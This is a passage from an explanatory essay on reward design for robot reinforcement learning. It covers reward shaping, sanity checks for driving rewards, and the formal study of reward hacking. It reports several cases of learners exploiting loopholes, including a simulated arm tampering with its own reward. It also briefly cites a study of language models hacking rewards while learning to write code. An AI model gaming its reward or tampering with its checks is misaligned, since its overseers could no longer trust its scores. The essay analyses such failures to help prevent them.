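The cloth task also shows why an easily measured proxy may be inadequate. Singh and colleagues tried a hand-written reward based on the distance between the gripper and its final position. The gripper went straight there, which satisfied the reward, but the cloth did not end up over the box. In the bookshelf task, the robot can use any of several empty slots. A single target photograph would rule out all but one, whereas the classifier can accept them all. Vision-language models can now judge success from a written description, without a collection of photographs for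 each task.

### Waiting for a success that never comes

If the engineer has a perfect success detector, a reward of 1 for success and 0 for everything else is faithful to the task, since only success scores. But Kober and colleagues point out that a learner can improve only if some of its attempts score better than others. A table tennis robot rewarded only for winning a match may wear out before it receives any reward.

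Suppose the lane car drives the 100-metre road with the obstacle between 60 and 70 metres, and gets a reward of 1 for reaching the end within ten steps without a crash. An untrained controller picks at random from the car's four moves at each step. Of the 1,048,576 possible sequences, 22,356 succeed, or about one in 47, which is often enough for the controller to learn from. If the car has to pass five such stretches in a row, starting each from the lane centre, and gets a reward only after the fifth, the chance of success falls to about one in 227 million. At a minute per run, the first success would take about 430 years on average.

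In a more realistic simulated test by Singh and colleagues, a robot arm had to open a cabinet door to 45 degrees using only camera images. When the reward was the true success signal, taken directly from the simulator, training failed in four of five runs. The learned classifier, retrained on the robot's attempts and the user's answers, was a less accurate measure of success, but training with it produced a success rate close to 100 per cent. One likely reason is that the classifier's output rises gradually as the scene comes to resemble success. Singh and colleagues encouraged this by also training the classifier on blends of two images, with the labels blended in the same proportion.

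The simulator's score was correct, but the robot still didn't learn, which complicates the claim that the score is the bottleneck. The problem could be attributed either to the optimiser needing more frequent feedback or to the score not providing it. Engineers nearly always change the score because that is quicker to try.

Kober and colleagues give the example of ball-in-a-cup, a toy in which a ball hangs from a cup on a string and the player tries to swing the ball up into the cup. The natural reward is 1 if the ball is in the cup and 0 if it isn't. To make the task learnable, the engineers had to use the distance between ball and cup, together with information about direction. Distance alone would be a poor guide, because a ball that hits the underside of the cup is very close to it but can't go in. The ball-paddling reward described earlier has a similar flaw, because a robot can earn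 it by lifting the paddle with the ball on it.

### Paying for progress

Reward shaping means adding rewards for intermediate behaviour to speed up learning. For the lane car, an obvious version is to give a reward of 1 for every metre it moves towards the end of the road, plus a bonus of 100 for arriving, which ends the run. But if the car can also reverse, and the reward for reversing is zero, it can collect 10 again and again by driving 10 metres forward and backing up 10 metres.

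Whether this beats driving to the end depends on the discount factor γ. Leaving the obstacle aside, the two behaviours have these returns:

| Behaviour | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Drive to the end, including the bonus | 104 | 187 |
| Go back and forth for good | 53 | 503 |

With γ = 0.9, the bonus comes soon enough to outweigh the endless small rewards. With γ = 0.99, a more common setting, the car collects far more reward by never arriving. A time limit would help only partly, because the best plan would then be to go back and forth for as long as possible and drive to the end just in time.

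In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded it for heading towards the goal and did not punish it for heading away. In a passage quoted in Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), they report that the bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. On a circle with a radius of 20 metres, the bicycle gets about 40 metres closer to a distant goal during half of each lap and 40 metres farther away during the other half, but only the first half affected the reward.

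### Shaping that cancels out

The remedy is to charge for moving away as much as one pays for moving closer. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this into a general rule. The engineer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for states that seem closer to success. A step from state s to state s′ then earns the extra reward

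F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

For the lane car, the potential could be minus the number of metres left, so it is −100 at the start and 0 at the end of the road. Without discounting (γ = 1), driving 10 metres forward adds 10 to the reward, reversing 10 metres subtracts 10, and a loop adds nothing.

To see what happens in general, write out the extra reward for a whole run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, discounting each step as usual:

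[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it again. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third subtracts that. After N steps, everything has cancelled except the two ends:

shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the run never ends, γ is below 1, and the potential is bounded, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) approaches zero as N grows. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the robot starts. Shaping therefore changes every controller's return by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. If the outcomes of moves are random, the same equation holds for every possible trajectory and therefore for their average.

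With discounting, a single loop no longer adds up to exactly zero. With γ = 0.9, the lane car collects the following shaping rewards:

| Behaviour | Shaping reward at each step | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| Stay parked at the start | 10, 10, 10, 10, … | 100 |
| Go back and forth for good | 19, 0, 19, 0, … | 100 |
| Drive to the end | 19, 18, 17, … 10 | 100 |

One loop earns 19, and standing still for the same two steps also earns 19 (10 + 9), so the car gains nothing by looping. All three behaviours get a total of 100, so only the original reward can make one better than another.

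Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of shaping is guaranteed to leave the best controller unchanged when the engineer can't assume anything about the original reward or how the robot's actions affect its state. They traced some well-known failures of shaping to rewards that took other forms.

### What happens when the run ends

Most robot training uses runs that end when the robot succeeds, fails or runs out of time. In these runs, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) doesn't vanish, and it depends on the robot's final state. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible final states. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The robot starts from a state with zero potential, so the shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ. For any γ above about 0.1, the worse outcome has the higher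 shaped reward.

Grześ solves this by setting the potential to zero in whatever state a run ends, even if a time limit cut the run off. The last step then subtracts from the reward whatever potential the robot has built up. The same state can keep its normal potential when it occurs in the middle of another run.

The lane car's first cost function gave parking zero cost, and the previous section fixed this by giving credit for distance covered. Without discounting, that credit is potential-based shaping with the final correction left out. If we add the correction, a car that stays parked for the whole run gets 100 at its last step, exactly as much as a car that drives to the end gets along the way, so parking again has the lowest cost. The theorem guarantees that shaping won't change which behaviour is best under the original reward, even if that reward is badly specified. Progress along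 the road was a missing part of the task, so it belonged in the original reward, where it could change which behaviour was best.

### How much a potential helps

The theorem concerns the best controller and doesn't guarantee that the robot will find it any sooner. To speed up learning, the potential has to be a good guide. Klassen explains that the ideal potential is the best return obtainable from each state, which is what the learner is trying to find out, but engineers can often estimate it. In one of Ng and colleagues' experiments, a simulated robot crosses a grid with a penalty of 1 per step, and each attempted move works 80 per cent of the time. They set the potential to minus the remaining distance divided by 0.8. For a task in which the robot had to collect four flags in order before going to the goal, they made the potential rise with each flag to give credit for completing stages.

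Many learning algorithms keep an estimate, called a Q-value, of the return that will follow each action in each state. Wiewiora (2011) proved that a learner that receives potential-based shaping makes the same updates as one that receives no shaping but starts with the potential added to its Q-values. The potential therefore acts as a first guess, which experience gradually corrects.

Reward shaping with a good estimate of each state's value, called its potential, can still fail if the program's Q-values start too high or too low. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) tested a program that had to cross a 25-by-25 grid using the ideal potential. When all Q-values started at 0, the program learned quickly, though its performance took a while to settle. When they started at 1 or −1, it had not learned the task after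 100,000 steps. If the starting values are too high, every action the program tries looks worse than the ones it hasn't tried, so it has to work through them all. If they are too low, the first action it tries can look better than the rest, so it keeps repeating it. Müller and Kudenko address this by adding a suitable constant to the potential of every state except the final ones. This keeps those states in the same order and has much the same effect as choosing better starting values, which is hard to do directly in a neural network.

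They also point out that shaping can give the wrong signal at individual steps even when the totals are right. The parked car above, which gets 10 per step for doing nothing, is a mild case. With the same potential and γ = 0.9, a car 50 metres from the end that backs up 5 metres gets 0.9 × (−55) + 50 = +0.5. The signal can be even more misleading at final states. If a car 50 metres from the end drives into the obstacle, the run stops, the potential jumps from −50 to 0, and the shaping reward is +50, which cancels the collision penalty of 50 used in the previous section. The totals are still right because a car that keeps going collects its 50 later. But a learner at the start of training hasn't learned that yet, and may learn to end the run by any available means.

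Perhaps partly for these reasons, robot engineers seldom use the safe form. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, studies that reported faster learning with it mostly used gridworlds or other simple systems, while most successes of reinforcement learning on robots have relied on simpler shaping without the guarantee. Sometimes engineers wouldn't want the guarantee, because they add a term, such as a penalty on jerky movement, to change which controller is best.

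### How experts choose rewards

Without a guarantee, designers usually rely on trial and error. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 practitioners who had designed a reward function in the past year, half of whom had most recently designed one for a robot. Twenty-two had refined their reward function by trial and error. Seven said they had seen the program exploit a loophole and had changed the reward to close it. Thirteen had changed the reward because learning had stalled.

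To study the results of this process, Booth and colleagues used a small simulated world called Hungry Thirsty. An agent lives for 200 steps on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. Drinking removes its thirst, which has a 10 per cent chance of returning at each step. The aim is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry. The designer sets four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A sparse reward of 1 when the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise matches this aim exactly.

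In one study, researchers first tested whether a reward function that works well with one training set-up works well with others. They trained agents with 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by how much the agents ate over the whole of training. When they changed the discount factor, γ, from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one, with a correlation of 0.07 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). One function gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Agents trained with it had an average eating total between 5,000 and 20,000 with γ = 0.99, and between 87,000 and 102,000 with γ = 0.8. The researchers also compared rankings of 107 reward functions between four learning algorithms and found correlations from −0.08 to 0.25.

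These figures probably overstate the problem a little. Changing γ can change which behaviour is best, as it did for the car going back and forth, so some of the disagreement is unrelated to how well the algorithm learns. Many of the 5,196 functions were also ones no sensible person would choose. Still, the result comes from a controlled comparison, and it fits the experience of Seo and colleagues, who had to change their walking reward when they changed the algorithm.

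Booth and colleagues then gave the task to 30 people they call experts. Most were PhD students, and all had either used reinforcement learning in research or passed a course that covered it in depth. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings, and could train as many agents as time allowed. Each person tried about four reward functions. All but one person shaped the reward, although the available algorithms could learn from the sparse reward.

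When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 final reward functions favoured the right behaviour. When they were in opposite corners, only 14 did. The other 16 (53 per cent) failed to encode the task, so even a perfect optimiser would have learned the wrong behaviour. That is a high failure rate for a problem with four numbers to set, though participants had to write a single reward function for all layouts and saw only one layout, picked at random, in each training session.

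The study also found that 15 of 22 people (68 per cent) had overfitted their reward to their algorithm or its settings. Booth and colleagues counted only people who had tried several reward functions and whose final choice was right in the easy layout. They retrained agents with all of each person's reward functions, using three standard algorithms. A person had overfitted if any rejected function did clearly better than the final one with at least one algorithm. This is a loose test, since a good all-round choice can easily lose to a rejected function with one of the three algorithms. I find the 53 per cent more worrying, because it doesn't depend on the choice of algorithm.

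Booth and colleagues asked the participants to think aloud, which gives some idea of why they went wrong. Most (83 per cent) rated how good each state was and used the ratings as rewards. Only 30 per cent mentioned that the algorithm adds rewards up over time. One participant ranked being neither hungry nor thirsty as best (a reward of 1), followed by being only hungry (0.3), being only thirsty (−0.35) and being both (−1).

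Under these ratings, an agent that stands at the water and drinks for all 200 steps collects 0.3 × 200 = 60 without ever eating. In the worst layout, the food is nine steps away, and the agent has only a 39 per cent chance of reaching it before getting thirsty again. If it does get thirsty, it loses 1 for every step of the way back. The best behaviour under this reward is therefore to keep drinking. Rewarding the lane car for each metre forward is the same mistake, because each reward seems reasonable but the total favours the wrong behaviour.

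Ratings of how good a state is can serve as a potential function. If the participant had used those four numbers as potentials to shape the sparse reward, each further drink would have earned 0.99 × 0.3 − 0.3, or −0.003, instead of 0.3. With the potential set to zero at the last step, the right behaviour would have remained the best one in every layout. Booth and colleagues similarly recommend that engineers define the reward twice, once to state the task and once as a setting that helps a particular algorithm learn. The reward that states the task still has to be correct. A program can check whether a gridworld agent is hungry, but for a robot draping a cloth, someone has to take the photographs and answer the queries.

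## Checking a score before a robot optimises it

An engineer can find many mistakes in a score before a robot trains on it by writing down a few trajectories, adding up the score of each and comparing the totals with what people would want. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) turned this idea into eight sanity checks. They applied the checks to 19 papers on learned driving, including all those they could find at the leading robotics and machine learning venues and some from specialist driving venues. They collected the full details for ten papers, mostly by writing to the researchers.

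| Check | What the engineer looks for |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Terms that reward a way of driving instead of a result |
| Preference order | Two trajectories that people rank one way and the score ranks the other |
| Risk tolerance | The crash rate at which driving scores the same as staying parked |
| Loopholes | Bad behaviour in trained controllers that the score encourages |
| Missing attributes | Outcomes people care about that have no term |
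| Redundant attributes | Two terms that measure the same outcome |
| Trial-and-error design | Weights tuned until one algorithm behaved well |
| Incomplete description | An unstated discount factor, time step or rule for ending a run |

A failure in the top half of the table means that the reward function has a fault, while a failure in the bottom half means only that it may have one.

### Terms that reward a habit

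Each term in a score should measure a result that somebody wants, such as arriving or not hitting anything. Many terms instead reward a habit that usually leads to good results, which is reward shaping even if the engineer doesn't think of it that way. Knox and colleagues draw this rule from the standard textbooks: "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". A designer who still wants shaping should write it separately from the true reward and use a form guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged, such as potential-based shaping.

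The lane car's progress and collision terms measure results, but its penalty for leaving the lane centre encourages the habit of staying centred. The penalty is not potential-based, because returning to the centre does not cancel it. It is also why stopping in front of the obstacle scored better than swerving. Without it, the swerve's total cost would be −100 instead of −40.

Thirteen of the 19 papers clearly used shaping, and two more arguably did. Their reward functions encouraged cars to stay near the lane centre, keep the steering straight or avoid changing lanes. These habits can be bad driving. For instance, a penalty on lane changes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Knox and colleagues studied ten of the papers closely, and eight of those used shaping. None of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward, and only two acknowledged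 using it. One of those two, on a racing game, reported that the cars did not find the best line because they always tried to stay in the middle of the track.

Deciding whether a term scores a result or a habit takes some judgement, since keeping out of the oncoming lane is a driving habit but also a legal requirement. Designers still score habits, though. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in the CARLA driving simulator, lists deviation from the lane centre among the most common reward terms.

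### Ranking a crash against a parked car

People find it hard to give drives consistent numerical scores, but they can often easily tell which of two drives is better. The engineer therefore picks two trajectories that nearly everyone would rank the same way and checks whether the reward function gives the better one the higher score. Knox and colleagues compared a drive that goes well until it crashes halfway to the destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. In seven of the nine papers for which they could calculate both scores, the crash scored higher.

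The lane car's score fails this check too, because with w_c = 50 the crash scored better than parking. Any w_c above 60, the number of metres driven before the impact, reverses that order. With w_c = 1,000 and w_d = 10, the swerve scores −40, parking 0 and the crash 940 (lower is better), which is the order most people would choose.

A penalty for lack of progress can have the same effect. Abouelazm and colleagues point out that a car stuck behind an obstacle may score better by hitting it than by waiting, because the waiting penalty keeps growing. If the penalty is 1 for each second of waiting and 50 for a collision, hitting the obstacle scores better than waiting for more than 50 seconds.

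A score can rank one pair of trajectories correctly and another pair wrongly. Even with w_c raised to 1,000, the car that drives 50 metres and stops still scores higher than the one that swerves. Knox and colleagues describe a related problem with rewarding every metre equally. A taxi that always drops its passenger off halfway gets the same reward for progress as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, yet they would much rather use the one that cancels.

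Some newer designs take away the credit a car earned for progress just before a crash. In *Beyond Policy Support* (2026), the reward covers stretches of 3.2 seconds, and a collision replaces the whole return for that stretch with −5. Under other designs, a car can still score more by crashing on the way to its goal than by staying put. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives simulated cars 1 for reaching their goal and −0.75 for each collision, and lets them drive on after a crash, so a car that hits another one and then arrives scores 0.25.

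### How many good drives pay for a crash

Getting the order right is not enough, because real driving always carries some risk. The next check finds the risk at which the score is indifferent between driving and not driving. The engineer takes a safe default B, a risky choice that ends badly, A, and the same choice ending well, C, and solves for the probability p of a good ending:

G(B) = p G(C) + (1 − p) G(A)

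where G is the return of a trajectory. For the lane car with w_c = 1,000, parking returns 0, the swerve 40 and the crash −940. The equation gives p = 940/980, or about 0.96. Put differently, 940/40 = 23.5 good drives pay for one crash. Those drives cover 2,350 metres and the crash adds another 60, so the score is indifferent at one collision every 2.4 kilometres. A car that crashes slightly less often than that scores better than one that stays parked.

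Suppose people would accept at most one collision per 500,000 kilometres, a figure chosen only for illustration. That distance is 5 million drives of 100 metres, each earning 40, so w_c has to be about 200 million. Few engineers would arrive at that number by picking a penalty that looks large. If the lane-centre term were deleted, each good drive would earn 100, and w_c would have to rise to 500 million.

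Knox and colleagues did this calculation for the same nine papers and compared the results with American crash statistics. They estimated the crash rate of a legally drunk driver aged 16 or 17 by multiplying the normal rate for that age by 37. Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, a controller that crashed 2,000 times as often as that driver would be acceptable. One of the nine was for the racing game, which should not be judged by the standards of real roads, and publishing a reward function in a research paper is not a proposal to drive a car on public roads with it. The drunk driver's crash rate is a rough estimate, but the gap is too large for its exact value to matter much.

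More recent rewards look similar. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives 100 for arriving and −50 for a collision, so one arrival cancels two collisions, ignoring per-step terms. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 for arriving, −10 for hitting a vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. Methods described as safe or risk-aware usually control risk by other means as well, so the cars would probably drive less dangerously than these numbers suggest. Still, the reward alone is a poor statement of what the designers want.

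A low collision weight can also be deliberate. Sisask et al. (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, draw each simulated car's weight at random between 0 and 1 to get traffic with a variety of drivers. A collision at 10 metres per second subtracts twice the weight from the score, and reaching a waypoint adds 0.25. The most careful cars therefore lose the equivalent of eight waypoints in such a crash, while a car with a weight of 0.1 loses less than one.

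### When the penalty is too large to learn from

The obvious objection to a collision weight of 200 million is that the car will learn to stay parked. An untrained controller crashes so often that driving scores far below 0 on average, while parking scores 0. Even a car that has improved to one crash in a million drives loses an average of 200 points per drive to crashes and gains only about 40, so parking still scores higher. But a parked car gathers no experience, so its driving never improves.

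Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but say the engineer should change the training rather than the statement of the task. The engineer could start from a controller that already drives reasonably well, or begin with a small collision weight and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. The small weight is then temporary shaping, and once it reaches its true value, the best behaviour is the one the true reward defines. They add that a fixed weight low enough for early training will be too low once the car can drive, so some adjustment is needed anyway.

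This is a convincing argument about what to write down, but it is less clear whether it solves the learning problem. If the weight reaches 200 million while the car still crashes once in a million drives, parking becomes the best choice again. A car that crashes that often should stay off the road, but a learner that settles on parking won't get better at driving. Also, at the target rate of one crash in 5 million drives, a batch of a thousand training runs will almost never contain a crash. Knox and colleagues reported no experiment and left it to future research to show that learning can work with such a reward.

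Another response is to lower the score for standing still. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) combines a large collision penalty with a penalty for unnecessary stops, to avoid overly cautious driving. The engineer then has to repeat the earlier comparisons, because lowering the score of a parked car makes crashing relatively better.

### Loopholes in hand-written rewards

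The remaining fault usually appears only after some training. If a trained controller keeps doing something undesirable, the engineer takes one trajectory where this happens, changes it just enough to remove the bad behaviour, and scores both versions. If the bad version scores better, the reward has a loophole, as in the example of the lane car that stops permanently at 50 metres.

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, found several such problems while teaching a simulated arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The arm learned nothing when it was rewarded only for the finished stack, so they added partial credit. In the final version, the arm earned 0.125 for having its fingertips around the brick, 0.25 when the brick was at least 3 centimetres above the table, and 1 for a completed stack. In one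 attempt, they had measured the grasp from the wrong point on the brick, and the arm learned to flip the brick over. Presumably this raised the measured point without lifting the brick, so the arm could satisfy a height rule that seems to require holding it.

In another attempt the arm learned to grip the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. In a third it picked the brick up but would not put it down, because it would lose the grasping reward before it got the stacking reward. With the final reward values, this last problem comes more from the optimiser than from the score. Under full shaping, holding the brick near its target scores at most 0.5 per step, or 75 over a 150-step run. Controllers that stacked reliably scored more than 100, so a learner that looked far enough ahead would let go of the brick.

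Popov and colleagues also trained controllers without partial credit. They started each attempt at a random point along the path of a controller that could already stack, and rewarded only a finished stack. Every training run succeeded. This supports the advice to fix the training rather than the reward, but the method requires a trained controller or a person who can demonstrate the task.

Loopholes can be hard to find by testing. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes a simulated arm that should reach for a target. In one small region of its workspace, the arm can tamper with its reward, as if by holding down a button. Random movement is very unlikely to reveal this, but a standard learning algorithm consistently learned to tamper once the target happened to lie inside the region during a run. A test that never put the target there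 would have missed the loophole. The same work simulates a legged robot whose faulty sensor adds a large bonus when the robot moves fast and hits the ground hard. The learner that received the bonus did worse at the real task than one that did not.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour, many directly from the researchers involved. In one, which involved real hardware but not a robot, an evolutionary algorithm had to configure a circuit to produce a steady wave, and the score rewarded any signal that looked stable for two milliseconds. The algorithm found a circuit that worked as a radio receiver and picked up signals from nearby computers. Dharna and colleagues say most experienced developers have learned to expect loopholes in most reward functions. Anecdotes can't establish how common loopholes are, because people don't usually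 collect stories about rewards that worked.

Published test suites also contain rewards that a robot can earn without doing the task properly. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examines the hand-written rewards for walking and crawling in HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for simulated humanoids. Of 67 trained controllers, nine reached at least 75 per cent of the reference reward, and human raters judged the movement of all nine unnatural. To rule out the learning algorithm as the cause, the researchers scripted two controllers by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned about as much reward. The only two raters were authors themselves, but few readers would count rocking in place as walking. In another suite, a robot that scratches a patient's itch scored well even though it at one point pressed on the arm with over 3 kilonewtons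 of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises engineers to record the real measures of success separately from the training reward. If the reward rises while those measures stay flat, someone should check what the robot is doing. Knox and colleagues saw no blatant loopholes in the driving papers, probably because the designers had noticed them during training and patched them.

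### Four warning signs

Patching a reward by trial and error is itself one of the warning signs. All eight teams that described their design process had done this until the car drove acceptably. Booth and colleagues later measured how often the practice produces a reward that fits only one algorithm or fails to specify the task. Knox and colleagues consider it legitimate in two cases: when the designer is tuning separate shaping terms, and when watching the robot has changed the designer's mind about the task.

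If an attribute is missing, something people care about has no effect on the score. The lane car's score has no term for comfort, so a violent swerve and a gentle one score the same. Redundant attributes count one thing twice, as when a reward penalises both collisions and repair bills. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) has separate penalties for abrupt steering and oscillating steering, and others for sudden changes of speed, changes in acceleration and jerk. Each is reasonable alone, but together they spread the weight on smooth driving over several numbers, and a designer can't easily tell what the total is.

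The last warning sign is an incomplete description. Only one of the ten closely studied papers fully stated its reward function, discount factor, time step and rules for ending a run. Those ending rules can matter as much as the reward because they can also prevent unwanted behaviour. For example, a simulated humanoid's run normally ends when its torso drops below a certain height. In a case from Dharna and colleagues, researchers who were looking for as many different gaits as possible removed this rule. The humanoid immediately fell over and learned to push itself along with its hips, its feet almost never touching the ground.

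### What reward hacking means

Researchers usually call the exploitation of loopholes reward hacking, a name that Knox and colleagues dislike because it blames the learner for correctly optimising a flawed score. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave it a formal definition. Take a written score and an intended one, and let J₁ and J₂ be the average returns of a controller under each. The pair is hackable if there are two controllers π and π′ such that

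J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Switching from π to π′ improves the written score but worsens the intended one. The scores are unhackable if no switch between controllers has this effect.

In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. A score that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable because it never ranks one set of clean rooms above another that the owner values more, although it gives the kitchen no value. A score that counts only the attic ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together, even though the owner would prefer the two rooms. Leaving things out is harmless only if everything left out matters no more, in total, than any single thing that remains.

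Unhackable scores are much rarer when controllers can act at random. Suppose the lane car's intended score has w_c = 200 million and its written score has w_c = 1,000. Both rank the swerve first, parking second and the crash last, so the pair is unhackable if those are the only possible drives. The pair becomes hackable if we add a controller that swerves successfully on 99 drives out of 100 and crashes on the other. Its average cost is about −30 under the written score, which is better than parking, but about 2 million under the intended score, which is worse than parking.

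Under either score, some mixture of swerves and crashes is as good as parking. If the two scores have different break-even mixtures, any mixture between them beats parking under one score and loses to it under the other. The scores agree on how every mixture compares with parking only if they share a break-even point, and the same argument applies to any other controller in place of parking. Skalse and colleagues prove that when all controllers that act at random are allowed, two scores are unhackable only if they rank every controller identically or one rates them all the same. A written score with the right order but the wrong risk tolerance is therefore always hackable.

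The proof covers tasks with a finite number of states, and Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict. Two scores count as a hackable pair if they rank just two absurd controllers in opposite orders, even if no learner would ever find those controllers. If the set of controllers is finite, useful unhackable scores always exist. The theorem rules out a simplified score that is safe under unlimited optimisation, so the engineer has to restrict either the controllers or the optimiser. Experiments are needed to find out how often hacking happens.

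### What a better optimiser does to a flawed score

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed scores for four simulated problems: controlling cars in traffic, setting restrictions in an epidemic, giving insulin to a patient and playing an Atari game. Some scores gave a term the wrong weight, some measured the wrong quantity, and one measured the right quantity over too small an area. They trained neural networks of very different sizes on each flawed score and evaluated them on the intended one.

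In five of the nine cases, optimising the written score led to poor results on the intended one. Larger networks tended to get higher written scores and lower intended scores. In four cases, the intended score dropped suddenly at a certain network size as the behaviour changed. The clearest example is a motorway junction where the intended aim is a short average journey and the written score is average speed. With small networks, the controlled car learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic a little. With larger ones, it stopped permanently on the slip road. The many cars already on the motorway no longer had to brake, so average speed went up, but the average journey became much longer because some people never arrived.

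An engineer who tested this score with a small network would have approved it. Checking whether it usually agreed with the intended score would not have helped much either, because the two were positively correlated in every case except the junction, even while the hacking went on. More training, finer control over the car's acceleration and better measurements could also lower the intended score.

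The pattern does not hold in the Atari game, where larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored higher on both measures. The insulin result depends on a debatable choice of intended score. Larger networks reduced the patient's medical risk, but Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because the treatment cost more. None of the four problems involves a robot arm or a walking robot, though the traffic cases are similar to the lane car example.

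Later work suggests that sudden changes are hard to predict. *SimHack* (2026), which studies language models learning to write code, found that the rate of hacking at the start of training does not reliably predict when hacking will take over. A simulation fitted to a few earlier training runs predicted the moment with reasonable accuracy, but nobody has shown that this works for robots. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* hypothesises that stronger automatic methods for designing rewards will widen the gap between high scores and natural movement, unless they also optimise for naturalness.

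The lane car shows why a better optimiser makes errors in the score matter more. With w_d = 10 and w_c = 50, a weak optimiser might try a few hundred sequences and settle on the swerve at −40, and nobody would notice a problem. With the same score, a stronger one finds that stopping at 50 metres gives −50, and the car no longer arrives. Progress in learning algorithms therefore makes the controller easier to obtain but means the score has to be more accurate, which is some of the best support for the bottleneck claim. The comparisons between crashing, parking and arriving stay valid when the optimiser changes, because they depend only on the score and the trajectories. But an engineer has to repeat the search for loopholes after every move to a larger network, a longer training run or a new algorithm.

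## What a single number can and cannot express

Raising a weight or deleting a term can fix a score only if some combination of terms and weights ranks behaviour correctly, and sometimes none does. People often confuse three questions: whether the designer's preferences fit on one scale, so that every behaviour has a value; whether rewards given step by step can add up to that value; and whether a weighted sum of the chosen features can equal it. Preferences may fit on one scale even though no weighted sum of the chosen features reproduces them.

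### A controller that no weights will pick

Suppose an engineer has three controllers that can get the lane car past its obstacle when there is oncoming traffic. One swerves out at once, one waits for a long gap, and one creeps past slowly. Each controller has a time cost and a risk cost, both on a scale from 0 to 10. The last row of the table shows the result of choosing between swerving and waiting by a coin flip before each drive.

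| Controller | Time | Risk | Sum with equal weights | Larger cost on a single drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Wait | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Creep | 6 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| Coin flip (average) | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

Among these three controllers, creeping is Pareto optimal, meaning that neither alternative lowers one cost without raising the other. Yet no choice of weights selects it. If time has weight w_t and risk has weight w_r, swerving costs 10w_r, waiting costs 10w_t and creeping costs 6w_t + 6w_r. The lower of the first two costs is at most their average, 5w_t + 5w_r, which is always less than the cost of creeping. As an engineer gradually raises the risk weight, the car swerves until the weights are equal and waits from then on, without ever creeping. Equal weights would select creeping if its time and risk costs were each 4 instead of 6.

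Flipping a coin between swerving and waiting averages (5, 5), which is better than creeping on both objectives. If controllers may act at random, then, creeping is no longer Pareto optimal, and linear weights correctly exclude it. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) gives the general result that linear weights can reach every Pareto-optimal controller when random choices are allowed, but may miss some when they are not. Even when random choices are allowed, no weights make the coin flip the single best option, because it can only tie with swerving and waiting.

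*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu et al., 2021) distinguishes between balancing objectives on average over many journeys and balancing them within each one. A delivery company that cares only about yearly totals should prefer the coin flip. The coin flip does not suit a passenger who wants every trip to be moderately quick and moderately safe, because each drive still has a cost of 10 on one objective. It is also unsuitable if a rule limits the risk of any single drive, or if other drivers need to predict what the car will do.

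Engineers can also settle for weights that are acceptable rather than best. Hayes and colleagues compare two studies of a wet clutch, which should engage quickly and smoothly. The first used a single reward and got acceptable results. The second tried several ways of combining the two aims, and some of its controllers were better than those from the first study.

### Tasks that no per-step reward can express

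Scoring each drive by the larger of its two costs would select creeping. But most learning algorithms need a Markov reward, which is given at every step and depends only on the current state and action. The larger of two totals doesn't split into such rewards, because the cost of another second's delay depends on how much risk the car has already run. Markov rewards are popular partly for computational reasons. Abel and Ho (2026) point out in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that these rewards suit dynamic programming, which breaks a long decision problem into shorter ones and underlies many planning and learning algorithms.

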